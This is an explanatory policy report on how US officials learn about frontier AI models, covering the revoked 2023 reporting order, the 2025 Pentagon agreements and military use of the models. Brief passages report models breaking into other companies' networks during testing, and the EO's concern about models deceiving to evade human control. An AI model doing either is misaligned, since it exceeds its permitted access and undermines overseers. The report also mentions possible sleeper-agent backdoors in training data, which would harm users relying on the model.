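# What the US government learns about frontier AI by buying it

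## What could officials see of AI training before and after January 2025?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build them and sell access to individuals, businesses and the US government. Officials learn something about a model by buying it, but for about a year they also had a stronger source of information. Under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, the Commerce Department could require companies to report on models they were still training or only planning. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and Congress has not passed a replacement, so what agencies learn as customers matters more than it used to.

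### From plan to release

Before training a frontier model, a company decides roughly how large the model should be, raises the money, and secures chips, electricity and data. The chips go into a cluster, a set of machines on a network fast enough for all of them to work on one computation. Outsiders can see some of this, such as a building site, a grid connection or a chip supplier's sales, but they cannot easily tell what the company plans to train there, or when.

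The next stage is the training run, the computation that produces the model. Computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that help determine its answers. Engineers measure the size of a run in operations, meaning additions and multiplications. Training usually starts with a long phase on bulk data, followed by fine-tuning, in which the company shapes the model's behavior with narrower exercises and human ratings. Hardly anyone outside the company can observe a run, except the cloud provider if the company rents its computers. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model on their machines.

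Once a model exists, staff test it, partly by red-teaming, which means attacking it on purpose to find dangerous abilities or ways around its safeguards. They may also use the model inside the company, for instance to work on code for the next one. It may be the most capable model in the world before anyone outside the company has used it. Outsiders know only what the company reports or what it lets invited testers try.

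Once a company releases a model, any paying customer can question it and measure its answers. Customers still can't see the schedule for the next model, and they learn little about how the company trained this one. Unless the company publishes the weights, they also have no copy of the model to examine.

An official could learn four kinds of thing along this path, and may have plenty of one and none of another.

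| Kind of knowledge | Example |
|---|---|
| A released model's behaviour | An agency runs a hundred of its own contracts through a chatbot on sale and counts the clauses it misreads. |
| An unreleased model's behaviour | Testers find that a model still inside the company can break into software that its predecessor could not. |
| The training run itself | A company discloses that a run has used 3 × 10^26 operations at a named site, and how it protects the weights from theft. |
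| The company's plans, including its use of models in its own AI research | A company intends to start a larger run within six months and to hand part of the design work to its current model. |

Advance notice of a training run counts as knowledge of plans, while figures from machines already at work count as knowledge of the run. None of the four kinds of knowledge is a good substitute for another. The number of operations gives only a rough idea of how capable a model might be, and a careful test of a released model gives no warning of its successor. The four also leave different amounts of time to act. Officials who know of a plan have months to prepare, while those who first encounter a model on release day learn of it no earlier than the public.

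### What companies had to report under the 2023 order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to stop users from exploiting these capabilities.

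Companies had to supply information on an ongoing basis under three headings:

- any current or planned activity to train such a model, with the physical and cyber protections around the training;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any model tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Separately, anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

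Biden presumably tied the duty to the size of a training run because a company can estimate size in advance, while nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty applied to runs above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. For computing clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. An actual run would take longer because real clusters do not sustain their theoretical maximum.

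The legal force came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president act to keep American industry ready for the national defence. Section 705 lets him obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Bullock's (2024) analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, notes that the government had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of particular industries, including AI in 1994. A standing duty to report was new. Prominent Republicans called it unlawful, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued that an emergency statute should not be used this way in peacetime. Bullock thought the objection stronger as policy than as law. Congress had widened "national defense" to include critical infrastructure, among other things, and presidents of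 both parties had used the act for purposes that had little to do with weapons, such as supplying California with natural gas in the energy crisis of 2000–2001.

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce used this power to send a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It later confirmed that it had collected the answers, which are not public because the act protects such submissions as confidential. In September 2024 Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the reporting thresholds, and said that the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The survey therefore probably gave officials more information about plans, security and clusters than about finished models above that threshold.

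### The quarterly rule that Commerce proposed

Commerce wanted to turn the single survey into regular reporting. On 11 September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's industrial surveys, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to conduct one within six months of the notice's due date. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

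Some of the rule's wording made it harder to stay under the reporting threshold. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning, so a company could not have left later phases out of its count. BIS also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. For clusters, it dropped Biden's condition that the machines be in a single data centre, but raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. BIS estimated that the paperwork would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, which looked light for companies of their size.

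Under the rule, officials would have had regular notice of planned runs, details of runs in progress and test results for models not yet on sale. BIS named every item in the table except a company's use of its own models in AI research. It could still have asked about that, since its questions had to cover Biden's topics but "may not be limited to" them. Bullock regarded this freedom as the most important part of the proposal. AI companies already shared some safety information voluntarily, but Bullock said a voluntary pledge obliges them to share only "whatever information they want to share, whenever they want to share it". Under the rule, BIS would have chosen the questions, and companies that failed to comply could have faced civil and criminal penalties.

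The companies did not oppose reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for twice-yearly instead of quarterly reports, more time to answer and secure handling of the data. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Bullock concluded that a lawsuit was unlikely and that BIS would probably adopt an amended rule soon, unless the next administration scrapped it.

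Trump won the election a few weeks later. On his first day in office he signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of his predecessor's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110 (item (ggg) on the list in the Federal Register, 2025). The order's opening statement of reasons covered diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but not AI. Trump also told the directors of his domestic and economic policy councils to review agency actions under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

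BIS never made its proposal final. The rule would have added section 702.7 to Title 15 of the federal regulations, but on 20 July 2026 Part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition. Trump had withdrawn the instruction to question AI companies, but the general rules for surveying companies remained, including the requirement to comply with Commerce's industrial surveys. Commerce could presumably send AI companies another one-off survey, as long as Congress keeps the underlying statute in force. That survey would cover a single point in time, without the six-month look ahead that the proposed rule would have provided.

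Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Several bills would bring back some kind of duty on developers. The best known is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026. It would require developers to report AI incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. These provisions would cover a subject that Biden and BIS had left to open-ended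 questions. The revised bill was still a draft as of 1 December 2026.

### The routes that remain

Without a reporting duty, federal officials have three main ways to learn about frontier models.

A government agency that buys a frontier AI model gets to use it, deals with the company's staff, and may obtain documents or briefings if the contract provides for them.

Officials can test AI models with the company's consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, does this under voluntary agreements. The June 2026 executive order on the most capable models also kept early government access voluntary and did not require licensing or preclearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

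Enforcement agencies and congressional committees with subpoena power can also investigate, and demand internal records that no customer would see, including records of training and plans. Such investigations may become more common. After Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas they would issue, and incoming committee chairs promised oversight of AI companies. But investigations are a poor substitute for quarterly notices, because they usually start after something has gone wrong and investigators have to know roughly what to ask for.

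Buying is the most routine of the three, and what it yields depends partly on the legal form of the deal.

The U.S. Code's *Using procurement contracts* (2021) requires an agency to use a **procurement contract** when the main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. These contracts generally follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for buying, which supplies default clauses and a procedure for disputes.

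An **other transaction agreement** (OTA) is a contract that the Pentagon can use to develop prototypes outside most of those rules. Officials write the terms they consider necessary for each deal. This may attract companies that would otherwise avoid the Pentagon, but it may also reduce oversight of costs, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

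When the government buys a product on **commercial terms**, under Part 12 of the FAR, it buys much as private customers do. Officials then start with roughly the information any large business customer would receive.

Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the government's rights depend on who holds the contract, which instrument governs it and how the model reaches its users. She is writing about limits on military use, but the same reasoning applies to what the government can learn. Under an OTA, which the Pentagon used for its 2025 award to Anthropic, officials can ask for almost anything the company will agree to, including early word of unreleased models. If they forget to ask, however, they have no standard clause to rely on. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) describes growing pressure to use OTAs for commercial products too, although the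 statutes tie them to research and prototypes.

Biden's reporting requirement covered unreleased models, training runs and at least some company plans, whether or not the government was a customer. A purchase starts with a product that a company has decided to sell. How much can officials learn from that product about how it was developed, and which of the four kinds of knowledge does buying it supply?

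## What did the 2025 Pentagon agreements ask the AI companies to share?

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build AI prototypes for the military. At least two of them, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, were other transaction agreements, which let officials ask for nearly anything the companies would accept. Officials asked mainly for briefings, and the companies agreed to tell the Pentagon how well frontier models perform, where the technology is heading and what risks the next models might bring. The published wording does not require the companies to report training runs.

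### The awards and the money

OpenAI won the first award in June 2025, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the other three on 14 July. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task over several steps with some independence. The office also wanted the military to gain experience with frontier AI and the companies to better understand national security needs. It did not list learning about the companies' development plans among its aims.

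An agreement's ceiling is the most the Pentagon can pay under it. The amount obligated, or legally committed, may be much smaller. For OpenAI it was $1,999,998 at the time of award, one percent of the ceiling. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* contrasted the deal with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which often advertise huge totals, spread them over many years and guarantee only a small part. OpenAI was supposed to finish by July 2026, but the deal has since come to look more like those contracts. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page of federal award data filed under the agreement's number, shows that the end date moved to June 2027 and the award's potential value grew by one dollar. Total obligations were still about $2 million when the record last changed, on 31 March 2026.

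The data on the July awards list one recipient as AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, which CDAO's announcement does not name. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* lists the same buyer, the same $200 million and the same initial $1,999,998, so AIQ Phase was very probably the contracting name for Anthropic, Google or xAI. The record names no parent company, so a search for the well-known names could miss the deal.

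OpenAI also had military work outside its CDAO agreement. In October 2025 U.S. Cyber Command gave it a one-year agreement worth $3.5 million for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. That is more than the Pentagon had obligated under the "$200 million" deal. Poulson calls it the company's largest public payout from the federal government in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, and notes that seeing the official disclosure requires a government login.

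The small sums probably limited what officials could insist on. Breaking Defense put the full $200 million at 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time, which makes the obligated amount about 0.02 percent. OpenAI could decline an intrusive question and lose the award with little effect on its revenue. But it used the award to launch OpenAI for Government, which coordinates its public-sector work, so it had reasons to keep the Pentagon happy. The agreement was also for a fixed amount and exempt from the federal Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how some contractors record their costs. To pay OpenAI, officials therefore had little need to ask what it spent on chips or training.

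### What the released papers contain

The terms became public because the news site The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which The Intercept published on 8 September 2026, draws on more than 400 pages covering the original agreements and later amendments. Many pages are heavily redacted. The amendments added items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

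The request covered only final, signed contract documents, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, so the papers record only what was promised. Any briefing slides or written forecasts from the companies would be elsewhere in the Pentagon's files. No briefing, forecast or exercise report has come out with the contracts, and the public can't tell from the contracts whether officials received any.

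The table lists the main activities in the wording The Intercept published. The second and third columns are inferences from that wording, and the redacted passages could change them.

| Activity | Knowledge it could supply | Who chooses what officials hear |
|---|---|---|
| Building and refining prototypes | The behaviour of released models and of versions adapted for the military | Partly officials, who can try the prototype themselves |
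| Briefings on model performance, applications and trends | The behaviour of released models; possibly unreleased models and plans | The company, within broad topics |
| Comments on the Pentagon's AI strategies | Hints of what the company expects to be able to sell | The company |
| Risk forecasting and threat ideation | Plans and the likely behaviour of unreleased models, at second hand | Mostly the company, which supplies the predictions |
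| Tabletop exercises | What company staff think models can or soon will do | Both sides, depending on the scenario |
| Seminars and training | The behaviour of released models | The company |
| Testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" (OpenAI only, and in part disputed) | The behaviour of a version that the public cannot buy | Unclear, because the latest text is redacted |

None of these activities clearly covers the original training run, though prototype work comes closest. Anthropic said in its announcement that it would look for where frontier AI could help the Pentagon most and then build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning is a form of training, and officials who supply the data will presumably learn something about how the company uses it. But fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so the Pentagon could help with it without learning how many operations the original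 run took, where it happened or how the company protected the weights.

The exercises and seminars are less formal. Under these agreements, engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, where people talk through an imagined situation. Suppose the scenario is an enemy using AI agents against a supply network, and an engineer remarks that such an attack is a year away, or that it would work today. Officials would learn something they might not have thought to ask about. But this would be one engineer's opinion, and they might have no way to check it. Google's agreement also calls for the company to lead several seminars on "responsible AI". These could teach officials how to use a product, but probably not much about the next one.

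### Information sharing

All four agreements contain a two-way "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets built around military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies and brief officials on model performance, on current or likely future applications, or on "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation".

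In this exchange, the Pentagon offers particular datasets, missions and plans, while the companies offer briefings on broad topics. The topics The Intercept quotes do not go as far as its description, which says the companies pledged to brief officials on their "inner workings". A briefing on performance could consist of test scores that the company has already published. Likely future applications are things customers might do with a model, and trends may concern the industry as a whole. The topics are also joined by "or", which suggests that they are examples and that a company need not cover every one. An official could ask about a company's next model, but the quoted wording does not require the company to answer.

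A meeting may still yield more than the contract requires. Someone who has spent a month with an unreleased model will find it hard to discuss the coming year without drawing on that experience, and a well-prepared official could learn a good deal from what that person takes for granted. How much the Pentagon learns then depends on who attends and what they ask. CDAO was poorly prepared for such meetings in June 2025, when Breaking Defense reported vacancies in key posts after the change of administration and rumours of cuts or a merger.

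Some of the information exchanged has little to do with the companies' models. Google, for example, agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified settings. These briefings could be valuable intelligence, since a large technology company may well see things that the military does not, but officials would learn about foreign actors and only incidentally about Google.

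The stated purpose of the companies' comments on strategy is to ensure that AI "can be delivered and scaled to meet the warfighter's needs", and a company that sells AI has a commercial interest in recommending more of it. If officials keep that in mind, they can learn from the comments what a company hopes to sell them.

If a company trained a model on the test datasets, the model might score well because it had seen the questions before, and the Pentagon would know less about how it handles unfamiliar work. The quoted wording is unclear on whether companies may train on the datasets. It includes helping them with the "development / release of technologies", so the Pentagon evidently expected its information to influence what they build.

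### Forecasting the next models

The agreements also schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The companies predict dangers that future models may pose and, as the phrase suggests, help officials think up ways someone could exploit those models. According to the contract language, frontier AI companies have "a clear vision of the next wave" of developments and can therefore help the Pentagon understand the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features". The purpose is "to avoid strategic surprise" and to reduce the risks.

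The forecasts are the part of the agreements closest to the early warning that Commerce wanted from its quarterly reports. In one respect, they could be more useful than a notice of a planned training run's size. If a company expected its next model to find software flaws that its current model misses, the people who defend military networks would learn from the forecast what to prepare for.

The company could forecast what "models" will do within a year or two without mentioning that it is training one, when the run will end or whether staff already use an early version. It could also leave out how it guards the weights, which matters a great deal if the model is as dangerous as the forecast implies. The quoted wording doesn't specifically cover companies using their own models for AI research. If that research is speeding up, a forecast of "near-term" models would hardly be complete without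 this information, but officials would get it only if the company brought it up or they asked.

Anthropic's public account of the task is narrower than the contract language. The company said it would draw on its risk forecasting and work with defence experts to "anticipate and mitigate potential adversarial uses of AI", meaning what enemies might do with it. A session on how foreign hackers could exploit chatbots already on the market would fit this description and reveal nothing about Anthropic's next model. The two accounts are compatible, and the company may have picked the part that reads best in an announcement. Still, the contract clause could lead to either a frank discussion of an unreleased model or a general talk about hackers.

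### Why a briefing is not a report on a training run

If one of the four companies planned to begin a training run above 10^26 operations in four months, the rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have required it to report the plan in its next quarterly notice and then answer Commerce's questions.

Under the information-sharing provision, the same company could send two researchers to the Pentagon with charts of how quickly AI agents are improving and some ideas for using them in logistics. Officials might find the session excellent, and under the published wording it would count as a briefing on future trends and applications even if no one mentioned the run. If an official asked about the run directly, the company might answer candidly, since it wants the Pentagon's business and may trust the people in the room. Or it might say that it doesn't discuss unreleased products.

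The Pentagon agreements also apply only to the companies that signed them, and a company whose briefing reveals little has probably still done what it promised.

The Pentagon could write a more demanding clause. In October 2026, following an order by President Trump, it issued guidance on buying "unbiased" AI. Depending on the intended use and the risk, buyers may ask for information about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The guidance shows that the Pentagon considers training a legitimate subject for a customer's questions. But it concerns the factual accuracy and political neutrality of models the Pentagon is buying, so it will not give notice of future training runs.

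By contrast, OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for classified networks came with plans for more discussion. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Pentagon's other name since September 2025), the company said it would take part in a forum for "ongoing dialogue on emerging AI capabilities", among other subjects. The forum may give officials early notice of new capabilities, and it may suit the companies because they can decide how much to tell.

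### The objection to self-reporting

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the Pentagon should not rely on AI companies to forecast the risks of their own products. She told The Intercept that the arrangement is a conflict of interest. In her view, the forecasts that companies have published so far offer little evidence and focus on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. An arms race would suit them because it gives the Pentagon a reason to buy. Talk of extinction also makes a product sound powerful, and it may draw attention away from more ordinary failures, such as a model misreading an intelligence report.

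Khlaaf also doubts that the companies are competent to help build the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. If the developers could not control a test, there is some reason to doubt their predictions about the next model. More broadly, she objects to companies judging risk in matters of life and death, and wants independent assessments instead.

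The argument for asking the companies is that only they have the information. Before a model's release, independent assessors can test it only if the company gives them access. Academic researchers can extrapolate from models already on sale, but company staff may have seen the next one work. Even Khlaaf's evidence about the break-ins came partly from the companies' own disclosures, although they made these after the break-ins and not as advance warnings.

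The Biden system also included self-reporting, although officials could compel companies to answer. If Khlaaf means that companies should supply no forecasts at all, her objection would also apply to much of that system. It is much stronger against an arrangement in which the company chooses the topic and supplies the evidence, and no one checks either.

The Pentagon could do some of the checking itself. If officials kept each forecast and compared it with the model the company later delivered, they would learn after a few rounds which companies predicted well. They could also notice which dangers a company had failed to mention. This requires staff who can test models without the company's help, and the Pentagon had been losing them. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf pointed out that the department had halved the office of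 its director of operational test and evaluation. She added that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon took to put together the four awards. With fewer testers, officials have to rely more on what the companies tell them.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The released papers have also started an argument over what OpenAI agreed to. One of them, an updated version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, lists the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI was to deliver. The mission models were for "national security problem sets", which the paper does not describe. It defines them as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, usually on safety grounds.

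A separate form signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of P00003 that day. OpenAI therefore appears to have promised the Pentagon a model that would rarely refuse a request.

OpenAI denies it. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the text appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. When asked, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed to The Intercept that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation.

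Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought the document might be a draft but was not sure what it was, and he promised to explain fully how the Pentagon came to release it. He later stopped replying. Some days later the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had supplied that version when The Intercept published its story.

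Both sides in effect agree that the Pentagon asked for the phrase, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed it. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever signed a contract containing it. The denials may be true, because a clerk could easily have pulled the wrong file and both parties should know what their contract contains. But OpenAI was publicly promising limits on military use, which gave both parties good reason to disown the phrase. The government's denial is slightly narrower than the company's. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase is not in "any active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier version contained it. Evans said OpenAI had never agreed to it.

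The next version, which OpenAI signed on 27 February for use on classified networks, has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. The government also redacted a section on "System Oversight". A readable clause provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

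The disputed clause affects what officials can learn about the model as well as how they use it. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, the chatbot declined. An official who ran the same test would learn that the public model refuses, but not how well it can rank targets, which they could find out by testing a version with few refusals.

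## What does the military learn by running and testing the models?

Once Pentagon staff use a model every day, officials can read its answers, count its mistakes and compare it with rivals instead of depending on the company's description. During 2026 the military gave frontier models to well over a million people and began putting several of them on its classified networks, so officials should know a good deal about models already on sale. But most of the public evidence is about how many people use the models, and little comes from tests.

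### Where the models run

Most military users reach the models through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first product. More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use it. When the second Trump administration took office, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, much of it built by military laboratories, according to James Mazol, a Pentagon official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper 2026).

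The portal passed one million users within two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). The Pentagon claimed 1.3 million by 1 May (Valinsky, *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*) and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In late September Mazol gave the total as 1.7 million, including about half a million who used it nearly every day. The same week, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) attributed that higher figure to another senior official. A weekly count cannot exceed the running total, and Mazol's number matches July's, so he was probably quoting an old figure.

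OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the portal on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had announced ChatGPT's arrival on 9 February. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini are all cleared for Impact Level 5, a Pentagon cloud security level for sensitive but unclassified information.

Anthropic's Claude was the only model available on the classified network until early 2026. After falling out with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 February and one with Google in April. On 1 May it announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, and it added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). Some sources therefore count seven companies and others eight. The updated release, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*,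 lists all eight.

The group is less varied than the list suggests. OpenAI said its entry referred to its existing agreement, and a Pentagon official said that some companies had active contracts while others had yet to sign one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*. Amazon and Microsoft are there to supply computing infrastructure, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, so officials will not learn about a new frontier model from either.

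The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for more restricted data. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the military would use the tools at those levels. Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon was not telling Congress or the public how it would use them.

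### What an operator sees

Suppose a supply officer asks a chatbot to list the trucks that a maintenance report marks as unfit. Her request goes to servers running the supplier's software, which usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions she does not see. A classifier, a separate program that looks for forbidden content, may check the request before the model writes an answer. Another classifier may check the answer before it appears on her screen.

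An officer using the model sees its answer or refusal and how long it took to respond. If the department keeps a log, its staff can study these exchanges across thousands of users. They can also give the model a fixed set of questions and score its answers.

| What officials can record | What they can learn | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Whether the model does a particular job well enough | Why it gave that answer |
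| Errors and refusals | Which tasks it handles badly or will not do | Whether the model or a classifier refused |
| Speed and usage | Demand, waiting times and running costs | Whether people are getting correct answers |
| Scores on their own tests | How suppliers and versions compare on those tasks | How the model will do on unfamiliar tasks |

A supplier can change a model's behaviour without replacing the model. In 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. Khlaaf, the AI Now scientist, told DefenseScoop that xAI's staff had caused this by updating the system prompt. An operator could not have told from the strange answers what the company had altered. Test scores can therefore go out of date whenever a supplier changes any part of the service, and officials won't know to repeat the test unless they notice the change.

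Running several models on one system lets officials compare them. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that people using Maven, a military system run by the software company Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster" than either. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports no scores from him and no description of the tasks. Michael was also defending the decision to drop Anthropic, so his remarks are weak evidence about which model is better.

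Individual users' experience can be just as hard to interpret. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This compares two whole working environments, and the official blamed the government's for the difference. GenAI.mil had no API access, so other software could not send requests to its models, and the official could not build agents there. Another senior official had said earlier in the year that staff had created 100,000 agents on the portal, so features may vary between users.

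The lack of an API also makes testing harder. A unit with API access can have a program ask a model a thousand questions overnight and repeat the test after an update, while a unit without it has to type the questions in by hand. CDAO, which runs the portal, may have better access than ordinary users, but it has not publicly described any such access.

Usage figures are a poor guide to quality. One official told Vincent about ordering staff to run every product through AI before bringing it to the office. Such orders raise usage whether or not the work improves. Yet the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January bases future funding mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact". Unless officials measure mission impact carefully, a heavily used model could keep its funding despite making mistakes that go unrecorded.

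Usage does reveal demand. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said in September that the department lacked the computing capacity to use AI in everything and should match the size of each model to the task. Officials could learn from their own records which work needs an expensive model and which a smaller one handles well enough. Early users were already sorting tasks informally, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never Heard*. They praised Gemini for memos and presentations but worried about invented facts and leaks of sensitive data.

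### What the supplier keeps

Access to a service does not normally include the model's weights. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop in 2025, "we do not share our model weights." Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first chief of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that receiving them would be "a big deal". With the weights, the Pentagon could run a model without the company's filters and keep one version unchanged while testing it. Its staff could also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed.

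The supplier also keeps the training data. Shanahan wondered what would happen if somebody had corrupted the data, or if China had had access to it. Khlaaf raised the possibility of "sleeper agents", harmful behaviours that stay hidden until triggered. Millions of ordinary conversations might never include the trigger, so heavy use would not rule out such behaviour. Inspecting the data might help investigators find it, but they could still miss it.

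Customers don't see the next model either, though they can estimate from successive releases how quickly a company's products are improving.

Under its terms for classified networks, OpenAI controls the safeguards around its models as well as the weights. It keeps "full discretion" over these safeguards, which it calls its safety stack, and runs and updates the classifiers itself. The deployment is cloud-only, which rules out installing a model on equipment in the field. OpenAI also says it will not supply models with the guardrails off or without safety training, which seems hard to reconcile with the disputed contract phrase about refusals. Officials therefore see the model and its safeguards working together, and may struggle to separate the effects of one from those of the other.

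OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify independently that the military respects its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. To do that, it presumably needs to see some of how the military uses the model. OpenAI may therefore learn a good deal about the military, while the military learns little about how the safeguards work.

Axios, citing The Information, reports in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* that Google gave the Pentagon more control by agreeing to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If officials asked Google to loosen a classifier and then repeated the same questions, they could learn which refusals came from the classifier and see more of what the model can do. Nobody has said publicly whether they have tried this, and the text of Google's agreement is not public.

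Under the same terms, Google may learn less about the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage". Hundreds of Google employees warned in a letter that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge because the work is classified.

### What officials can learn from open weights

Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models, which companies use to build AI agents, and not its chips. The models are open-weight, so the Pentagon can download them. Reflection, a newer company, also plans to publish its weights. A buyer with its own copy of the weights can inspect the model's internal calculations, run as many tests as it likes and keep the results from the developer. The developer also can't change that copy during a test.

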